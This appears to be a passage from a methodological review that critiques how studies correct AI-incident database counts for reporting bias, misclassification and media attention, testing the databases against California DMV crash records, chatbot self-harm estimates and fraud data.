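The correction raises the count only if recall is lower than precision. Lambros and Wilson write that low-precision categories get "large upward corrections", but they also write that misfiled records make the true count lower than the observed one, and only the second statement follows from the formula.

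The formula recovers only the number of *records* that belong to a category, although they call the result the true underlying rate at which incidents occur. Suppose 1,000 incidents of some kind happen and 50 reach the four databases. The classifier assigns 60 records to that category, 40 of them correctly, so precision is 67% and recall is 80%. The corrected count is 60 × 0.67 / 0.8 ≈ 50, which matches the number of incidents in the databases but omits the 950 that never reached them.

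Nobody had measured recall for the AIAAIC records in 16 of the 20 categories, so the model uses a Beta(1, 101) prior, which has a mean of about 1%. This is equivalent to starting with a uniform prior and then seeing the classifier miss 100 cases out of 100. Lambros and Wilson describe the prior as conservative, but it implies a very large upward correction. Precision is also unmeasured for these records, and its prior has a mean of one half.

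If the classifier assigns 10 AIAAIC records to one of the 16 categories and 5 are correct, dividing 5 by the prior's median recall of 0.7% gives an estimate of about 730, more than twice the number of labelled AIAAIC records in all categories combined. The prior's 90% range for recall gives estimates from about 170 to 9,800, and the average estimate is infinite, as with the earlier Beta(1, 9) prior. A category with the same counts and a measured recall of 50% would get an estimate of 10. The full model may reduce this difference by drawing on the security records, but the AIAAIC counts can't show that the prior is wrong.

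The measured values also have a weakness. To create the answer key, one reviewer, the project's author, labelled each of 1,200 records from its text, looked at the language models' votes, and then made a final decision. The first labels disagreed with the models' consensus on roughly 900 records (about 75%), and the final labels disagreed on 553. The reviewer therefore switched to the models' answer in about 350 cases after seeing it. Some of those changes were probably right, but any that were wrong make the classifier look better than it is.

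About 38% of the checked records belonged in none of the 20 categories, but the base classifier still assigned them to categories. (Elsewhere the paper reports that the language models' consensus placed 2,394 records outside all the categories, which is hard to reconcile with the 38% figure.) Multiplying by precision can remove such misclassified records on average. They are probably most common in AIAAIC, which covers every kind of AI harm, but nobody measured precision there.

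The corrected ranking agrees only weakly with the practitioners' vote. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. This is weak evidence about whether the correction works, because about 29 practitioners scored how important each risk was, while the model counts records.

The largest disagreements between the vote and the incident ranking suggest that some risks leave more records than others. Prompt injection, an attack in which planted instructions hijack an AI model, is first in the vote but twelfth in the incident ranking. Lambros and Wilson suggest that this is because defences stop most attempts, but successful attacks that nobody notices would also lower its rank. Tampering with an AI agent's stored memory is fourth in the vote and sixteenth in the incident ranking, perhaps because the threat is new.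 The model of the incident data has no term for such differences in reporting.

Lambros and Wilson also tested four other classifier setups, and none did better than the one they used. The original classifier's ranking correlated at 0.918 with the ranking from the reviewer's labels, so the order of the categories is fairly stable for these records. Neither test covers incidents that never entered the databases.

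### Media attention and growth in use

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for late reports, exposure and media attention together. They analysed 296 deepfake incidents that the AIID recorded between March 2017 and September 2025.

They first raised the counts for the last four months to allow for late reports, multiplying the newest month by up to five. Next they needed a measure of exposure. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so they used the stars that users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, had given to eight tools for swapping faces or cloning voices. A star loses half its weight every 24 months. They then fitted a negative binomial regression, with Google searches for "deepfake" as the measure of attention:

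```
log(expected count) = constant + time + time² + attention + log(exposure)
```

Each of the first four terms has a coefficient that the regression estimates. Finally, they calculated what they call "media-adjusted excess risk":

```
excess risk = log(count / exposure) − log(expected count / exposure)
            = log(count / expected count)
```

Exposure cancels in the last step, so it affects the result only through the expected count. The expected count also includes the two time terms, which absorb any smooth growth that attention and exposure don't explain, including real growth in harm. If harm per tool had grown every year exactly along the fitted curve, the excess risk would have been zero throughout. The signal shows whether a month had more or fewer records than the curve predicts, not how risky deepfakes were.

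From February to September 2025, the AIID gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the period studied, but the excess risk was close to its long-run average. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to the growing availability of tools, and leave open whether the risk had returned to normal. However, the fitted time trend was also rising, so the near-average excess risk doesn't even show that incidents per star had returned to their earlier level.

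Months with no incidents are also a problem, because the formula takes a logarithm and zero has none. Before March 2022 the database averaged 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so most months had none and have to be given a substitute value. If the regression predicts 0.2 incidents, substituting 0.5 puts an empty month well above the curve, and substituting 0.1 puts it below.

The attention correction is very uncertain. Counts were 1.88 times as high when searches were one standard deviation above average, but the standard error implies a 95% range of about 0.85 to 4.2. For a month with searches two standard deviations above average, the 95% range for the number to divide the count by is therefore about 0.7 to 18. The regression uses only the best estimate, about 3.5, so the excess-risk signal does not reflect this uncertainty.

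### When did deepfake risk rise?

Abraham and colleagues used an algorithm to look for lasting shifts in the signal's average. The main shift came in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. For the next 43 months, the signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean. They link the shift to the release of Roop and FaceFusion, two face-swapping tools. But in their own list of tools, they write that Roop set off a viral explosion in 2023, which is too late to explain a shift in early 2022.

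The date also depends on the settings:

| Analysis | Start of the high-risk period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, with three periods | March 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 24 months, as in the main analysis, but the test finds four periods | September 2021 |
| Algorithm set to find five periods | January 2023 |

In the version with five periods, the average signal from October 2021 to December 2022 is the same as from 2017 to mid-2020. The signal starts rising in January 2023, when the raw counts also began to rise sharply, so it no longer gives an early warning.

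All the versions show a quiet period followed by a high one, and Abraham and colleagues treat this stability as a reason to trust the signal as a diagnostic aid. The stability is good evidence that the pattern is in the records, but it can't show that the pattern is in the harm, because every version uses the same records.

Suppose 65 deepfake incidents had occurred every month since 2017, and the AIID had recorded 0.5% of them before 2022 and 10% afterwards. Its count would have risen from about 0.3 a month to 6.5, close to the counts it actually shows. Changing the weight of a GitHub star or the sensitivity of the algorithm wouldn't reveal that the true rate had stayed constant. Harm almost certainly did rise, but part of the increase in records could easily have come from a rise in the share of incidents recorded. The AIID opened only in 2020, so someone had to add every earlier case retrospectively.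 Abraham and colleagues themselves write that no adjustment can fully separate the 2023 surge from contributors' greater vigilance.

Testing accuracy requires an outside record, which was available for driverless cars but not for deepfakes. The conference abstract concludes that applying statistical methods to incident databases alone is not enough, and presents the framework as a way to structure expert judgement.

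The signal is even less suitable for judging policies. Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before each of 22 interventions with the three months after. Risk fell sharply after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020 and rose sharply after Facebook launched a contest to detect deepfakes in December 2019. Both changes were statistically significant. But at 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month, a three-month window typically holds one incident or none. The results probably reflect how the method treats nearly empty months more than any effect of the two interventions.

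### Dividing by the amount of AI news

The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a presentation about its monitor, corrects for media attention in a simpler way, by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related events in the news. The count of incidents is rising, but this share is stable.

The division works if the press becomes more likely to cover every kind of AI story by the same factor:

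```
           incidents × chance of coverage
share  =  ---------------------------------
          all AI events × chance of coverage
```

The result is the share of AI news that concerns harm. If companies launch three times as many products and AI causes three times as many incidents, the share stays the same while harm triples. Harm *per use* is then unchanged only if AI use grew as fast as AI news. The share can fall because journalists have become more interested in data centres or stock prices.

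The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, by their share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while its count rises. For example, if cyberattack stories rose from 100 of 400 to 150 of 900, their share would drop from 25% to 17%.

### Averaging several series

The incident index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which rose 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025, comes closest to combining several biased sources. It takes a plain average of four series after dividing each by its 2023 value. Suppose harm grew by a factor g and reporting in the four series grew by factors d1 to d4. If all four series track the same harm, then

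```
index = (g×d1 + g×d2 + g×d3 + g×d4) / 4
      = g × average of d1 to d4
```

The index equals the growth in harm only if the reporting factors average one. A multilevel model that centres the drifts on zero makes much the same assumption, but as an explicit prior that a reader can change.

The report lists biases for each series without estimating any of them. The number of lawsuits, for example, depends on how the legal market responds to AI as well as on harm. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures depend on the companies' detection, which can be far from complete. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest.

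The average is sensitive to missing data. Some of the company figures are missing for 2023, and Anthropic's count of reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children was zero that year. Without the AIID and the lawsuits, the index rises 146-fold instead of 3.8-fold, and incidents per unit of use rise more than sevenfold instead of falling by 80%. The report attributes this to the missing data, which is probably right, but the fall in incidents per unit of use still depends on including at least one of those two series.

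Comparing figures within one company avoids mixing such different series. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12%. Better detection could be hiding a larger improvement. The report claims only that use is growing faster than incidents, and states that it doesn't estimate an absolute rate.

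*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), another paper on insurance, avoids the problem by using past losses to judge how large a loss might be, but not how often AI agents cause losses, because insurers don't yet have a systematic history of claims.

### Forecasts of the count

Forecasters have fitted regressions to the AIID's yearly totals and extended the curve to 2030. These forecasts predict how many records the database will hold. They can correctly predict years left out of the fit even if the database misses 99% of incidents, as long as the record count keeps following the same curve.

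Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that AIID incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. If records grew at that pace for five more years from the 362 in 2025, there would be about 2,750 in 2030, or 7.6 times as many. Even if that forecast were exactly right, the number of incidents would have grown only 2.5-fold if the share of incidents reported rose by 25% a year, and about 13-fold if that share fell by 10% a year.

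The recorded total for a year can also change over time. Booth reported that the count for the first ten months of 2025 had passed the 2024 total of 233. If the count was only just above 233, scaling it up to a full year would have given about 280, well below the 362 that the database later showed. Late additions could account for part of such a gap.

### What comes closest to a bias term for each source?

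The table shows which corrections the main attempts make.

| Work | Late reports | Exposure | Wrong categories | Attention | Bias of each source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambros and Wilson | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Abraham and colleagues, deepfakes | Yes | GitHub stars | No | Google searches | No |
| OECD presentation | No | No | No | Amount of AI news | No |
| *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | No | Index of AI use | No | No | Described, not estimated |

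Lambros and Wilson's model looks most like the multilevel model described earlier, because it has separate precision and recall values for the security records and the AIAAIC records. But these values describe how well the classifier sorts each group, not how many incidents each database misses. The three security catalogues also share one set of values.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) does include reporting rates, but for groups of people instead of databases. It considers a system where people report harm they have experienced, and it allows for false reports. With every reporting rate measured relative to the average for the whole population, its definitions give

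```
                      group's reporting rate − false-report rate
share harmed  =  ---------------------------------------------------------
                 reporting rate of harmed members − false-report rate
```

If a group reports at 1.2 times the average rate, its unharmed members at the average rate, and its harmed members at twice the average rate, then (1.2 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 20% of the group suffered harm. If the harmed members instead report at three times the average rate, the share is 10%. The paper notes that one can't estimate these rates from reports alone, so the group's count has the same weakness as a database's count.

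*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses capture-recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions are missing from incomplete logs. All its data are synthetic, so it tests the method but does not estimate how many real actions or incidents are missing.

Other researchers ask how strong a bias would have to be to explain their result. Besides the bounds discussed earlier, Srivastava and Sah suggest the *E-value*, which measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both automation and harm to produce a false association. If highly automated systems have three times the recorded rate of harm, the E-value is 3 + √(3 × 2), or about 5.4. This overstates how well the result withstands under-reporting, because the whole difference would disappear if incidents involving highly automated systems were only three times as likely as others to reach the database.

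Most work on incident data acknowledges reporting bias but does not correct for it. *The Agent Incident Registry* warns that none of its counts estimates how common failures are, partly because people seldom report cases where safeguards worked. Allmendinger and colleagues note that their results may differ for companies that get less press coverage.

A model with a bias term for each source and category would need every database to use the same categories. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AIID hosts several classification schemes, and nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. An analyst would therefore have to classify the records again, and could use Lambros and Wilson's correction for the mistakes:

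```
records filed = incidents × reporting probability × recall / precision
```

Checking a sample of each database's records would give its recall and precision. The reporting probability would still have to come from somewhere else.

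## How well do incident databases track harm where a fuller record exists?

For a few kinds of harm, there is a fuller record than the news-based databases provide. Comparing the two can test whether a constant bias term is realistic. If a database always records the same share of incidents, its count must rise and fall in proportion to the count in the fuller record, apart from chance variation.

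### Driverless cars in California

Companies that test driverless cars on California's public roads must report every collision that causes damage or injury to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the vehicle incidents in the AIID, month by month from January 2019. The AIID listed between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the DMV reports covered between 0 and 22 collisions a month.

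The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. Because news coverage takes time, Abraham and colleagues also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the AIID two months behind, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

They also sorted the months of each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 13 of 85 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of only 0.062. This measure puts the AIID at a disadvantage because months without an incident were assigned to a separate phase that never occurred in the DMV series. Since 46 of the AIID's months had no incidents, at most 39 could have matched.

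Finally, they used the same algorithm as for deepfakes to search both series for lasting shifts. It found five in the DMV series (April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024) and three in the AIID series (February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024). The two matches are weak evidence that the AIID tracks crashes. All the dates are a multiple of five months apart, which suggests that the software considered only every fifth month. With so few candidate dates, randomly placed shifts would produce at least two matches about a quarter of the time.

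The reported period is also inconsistent. Abraham and colleagues describe the overlap as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but they report results for 85. The DMV series probably runs almost a year longer than the AIID series, because they count 793 DMV collisions, and California DMV's public list has about 670 crashes up to February 2025 and about 790 up to the end of that year. If they treated the extra months as having no AIID incidents, this reduced the agreement between the two series, though probably not by much.

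### How high could the correlation have been?

Small counts keep the correlation low even if the database records a constant share of incidents. The AIID averaged about 0.6 vehicle incidents a month, so whether a month has none, one or two is largely luck. Suppose that the true rate of crashes varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 50% of its average, and that the AIID's expected count follows it exactly:

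```
standard deviation from real changes  = 0.5 × 0.6        = 0.3
variance from chance                  = 0.6
total variance                        = 0.3² + 0.6       = 0.69
correlation with the true rate        = 0.3 / √0.69      ≈ 0.36
```

The DMV counts also vary by chance, which lowers the figure further. They average about 9 a month, with a standard deviation of about 4.75. If the two series recorded separate crashes that followed the same underlying rate, the expected correlation would be about 0.23. If the AIID incidents were instead a random sample of the crashes in the DMV data, the two series would share some of their chance variation, and the expected correlation would be nearly 0.4.

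With 74 months of data, a measured correlation of 0.123 has a 95% range of about −0.11 to 0.34. This range includes both 0 and 0.23, so the test can't distinguish a database that follows the crash rate in exact proportion from one that doesn't follow it at all. The result does count against the AIID being a steady random sample of the DMV's crashes, though a database built on news wouldn't be expected to be one. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the AIID signal carries essentially no information about the DMV phases. The data support a weaker conclusion, that 0.6 incidents a month is too few to show much about any single month.

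### What happened when Cruise stopped driving

One large, known change is a better test of the databases than dozens of small ones. Cruise, which along with Waymo accounted for most of the reported collisions, suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The California DMV's list has 88 crashes in the six months before October and 36 in the six months after October, a fall of about 60%.

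If the bias term were constant, the AIID count should have shown the same 60% fall, from perhaps five incidents in half a year to two. Instead, the AIID series rose by 0.37 standard deviations as press coverage spiked, probably about two extra incidents over the six months. A rise that small could easily be chance if the expected count had stayed level, but it is harder to explain as chance if the expected count had fallen by 60%. This is the best evidence in the vehicle data that the share of incidents the AIID records isn't constant, although it rests on a handful of incidents.

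A model fitted to both series would still have estimated a fall, because the DMV's larger counts would outweigh the AIID's. A model fitted only to the AIID would have estimated that crashes held steady or rose, and most AI harms have no record comparable to the DMV's.

### Do the two series count the same thing?

In the AIID's defence, these series should not be expected to match, because the DMV list covers test vehicles in California, while the AIID set also covers other places and other kinds of system. Of the three incidents that Abraham and colleagues' severity scale rates highest, one concerned the Waze navigation app during a wildfire and another concerned allegations that Tesla misdescribed its driver-assistance software. Only the third, the Cruise dragging case, involved a driverless car in California. The paper dates that case to January 2023 in one place and October 2023 in another,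 which matters because the series has at most four incidents a month.

The AIID could in principle hold a constant share of some wider set of vehicle harms, but no full record of that set exists to check it against. NHTSA, the federal regulator, explains that the makers of driver-assistance systems may never learn of a crash unless the car's owner contacts them.

The AIID contains far fewer crashes than the DMV list. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous test miles in California. The AIID had 39 vehicle incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles, while the DMV list has about 490 crashes, or 21 per million. Abraham and colleagues note that the AIID rate is close to the national rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers, about 2.1 per million miles, but warn against comparing the two. The DMV rate, about ten times the human rate,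 supports their warning, though many of the DMV crashes are too minor for anyone to call the police.

The DMV record also has gaps. The reporting duty applies to companies that are testing, but California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* lists three companies with permission to offer the technology commercially outside a testing programme. A bill from the 2023–24 session (LegiScan, *CA AB3061*) would have required reports during both testing and commercial operation, which suggests that the existing duty stopped at testing. Crashes may therefore be missing from the record once a company moves from tests to paid rides. According to CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025), test mileage fell by more than half in the year to November 2024, to about 4.5 million miles. Driverless mileage nationwide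 was growing fast over roughly the same period.

Crash counts grew at different rates in California's record and the federal one. From 2024 to 2025, the crashes on the DMV list rose from 102 to 138, a factor of 1.35, while federal crash reports rose 1.9-fold. The federal order covers every state, includes commercial services as well as tests, and was amended in mid-2025. A model that used the DMV list as its reference series would estimate that the federal register had become 40% more complete in a year, even though the amendment was removing reports from it.

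The DMV series will probably shift again, since California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces wider collision reporting. It also announces a requirement to report miles travelled. The mileage will help, but *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system in a more complex environment has more opportunities to crash.

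### Could experts read the database better than an algorithm?

Abraham and colleagues take the poor match as a reason to rely on people who know the industry. They tried the method themselves, using only the AIID and without convening a panel. They left out incidents involving Teslas, which human drivers supervise, and found that nearly all the rest came from California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that the number of incidents mostly follows the number of miles driven. They picked out three turning points from the individual reports: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023.

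The AIID reports successfully captured Cruise's exit. The algorithm found no shift in the AIID counts near that date, but readers of the articles learn that Cruise had stopped driving, which is information about exposure that the counts lacked.

The two arrivals match the DMV list less well. The list has eight collisions from 2015 involving cars from Google, whose project became Waymo. Cruise first appears in January 2016 and accounts for more than half of the crashes in 2019. June 2022 may mark the start of a larger commercial service, but a reader of the AIID would have dated Cruise's arrival on the road more than six years too late. The reading also shows none of the shifts that the algorithm found in the DMV data in April 2020, February 2021 and November 2024.

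This was also a lenient test, because Abraham and colleagues had the DMV data for the same paper. A stricter test would ask experts to date the changes before they saw any official figures. The assumption that cars don't become more dangerous also rules out one of the things incident monitoring is supposed to detect. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reading identifies changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

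### Chatbots and self-harm

The vehicle test compares a database with a register, but for chatbot conversations about self-harm, the best available comparison is an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. If the databases had recorded a constant share of these conversations, their counts would also have risen by a factor of about 1.7.

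| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Growth relative to harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 | 1 |
| AIID, all matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 | 3.6 |
| AIID, individual people only | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| OECD monitor, all matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 | 5.8 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |

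Based on the full counts, the AIID gained 3.6 times as many entries per harmful conversation in 2025 as in 2024. Exposure tripled over the same period, so a model that assumed the AIID's bias was constant would have estimated that the rate of harm doubled. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the rate fell to about 0.56 of its 2024 value.

The factor of 3.6 is partly due to safety tests and composite accounts among the AIID's 2025 entries. Without them, it is 1.8. The OECD monitor also gives 1.8 after cleaning, but this agreement is weak evidence because the two databases share news sources and start from only one or two cases.

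Even the 1.8 doesn't measure reporting alone. Because the databases mostly record serious outcomes and the estimate counts bad replies, the ratio combines two things:

```
individual cases          serious outcomes          individual cases
----------------------  =  ----------------------  ×  ------------------
harmful conversations     harmful conversations      serious outcomes
```

The ratio would rise if journalists covered a larger share of deaths or if a larger share of harmful conversations ended in death. We would need a count of the serious outcomes to tell these apart. Late reports may also change the ratio, since families may still file lawsuits over deaths in either year. Chance alone could explain the rise, because the 90% range for the increase from two cases to six is a factor of about 0.7 to 21, which includes the 1.7 that a constant share would give.

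As described earlier, the estimated millions apply OpenAI's 0.15% figure to every month and treat other companies' chatbots like OpenAI's. They also depend on three other assumptions:

- The number of users comes from a few published totals for ChatGPT, with straight lines drawn between them. An 18% US share and figures on web traffic turn these into US users of all chatbots, about 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
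- Each user with a conversation at risk counts as one conversation a week. In reality, some people have several, and a long conversation can count more than once.
- The share of bad replies is 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These figures come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately challenging conversations, and none covers the models before GPT-4o.

This result is especially sensitive to the share of bad replies in 2024. If that share was 40% instead of 60%, harmful conversations rose 2.5-fold, and the AIID's individual cases per harmful conversation rose by a factor of only 1.2. If it was 80%, cases per harmful conversation rose by a factor of 2.4. The evidence for a change in reporting is therefore no firmer than a guess about models that OpenAI's published tests didn't cover.

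The yearly totals also hide a rise and fall in the monthly number of harmful conversations. On these assumptions, that number would have peaked at roughly 650,000 around July 2025 and then dropped by about four-fifths. By December 2025 it would have been about the same as in January 2024, because seven times as many users got bad replies about an eighth as often. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a spike and reversal within a period as a steady change. The months around that drop would test a constant bias term much better than two yearly totals do, but twelve entries are too few to divide by month.

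### Scams, wrongful arrests and cyberattacks

Mengesha and colleagues' appendix allows three rougher comparisons.

| Harm and period | News-based databases | Other record |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake investment scams, 2024 to 2025 | AIID: 13 to 21 entries | FBI complaints of investment fraud: 48,000 to 73,000 |
| Wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors, 2022 to 2024 | AIID: 6 to 6 entries | American Civil Liberties Union's list: 2 to 2 cases |
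| AI-enabled breaches at large financial firms, two successive years to October | AIID: 1 to 2; OECD monitor: 3 to 4 | Verizon's count of breaches in the whole financial sector: 927 to 1,300 |

AIID entries on scams rose by a factor of 1.6 and complaints by 1.5, so entries per complaint hardly changed, which is consistent with a constant bias. But the complaints cover all investment fraud, and the FBI's report had no section on AI until the 2025 edition. If the share of scams that used deepfakes doubled over the year, deepfake scams tripled and the AIID's share of them fell by almost half. Complaints are also a partial record. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation.

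For wrongful arrests, the other record is smaller than the AIID. Both lists depend on cases that reached a court or the press, so their flat counts don't show that the number of wrongful arrests stayed flat. Police searches with one commercial face-recognition tool doubled between 2023 and 2024.

A reference record can itself drift, as the breach data did. Breaches across the sector rose by 40%, while the number at firms with 1,000 or more employees fell from 117 to 50. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations send data to Verizon. An analyst who treated the large-firm figures as the true count would conclude that the incident databases had become several times more complete.

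None of these comparisons has enough incidents for a firm answer. A database would need roughly 80 to 100 incidents of the same kind each year to show reliably that the share it recorded had risen by half from one year to the next, even with a perfect reference record, but the AIID had 39 vehicle incidents in four years.
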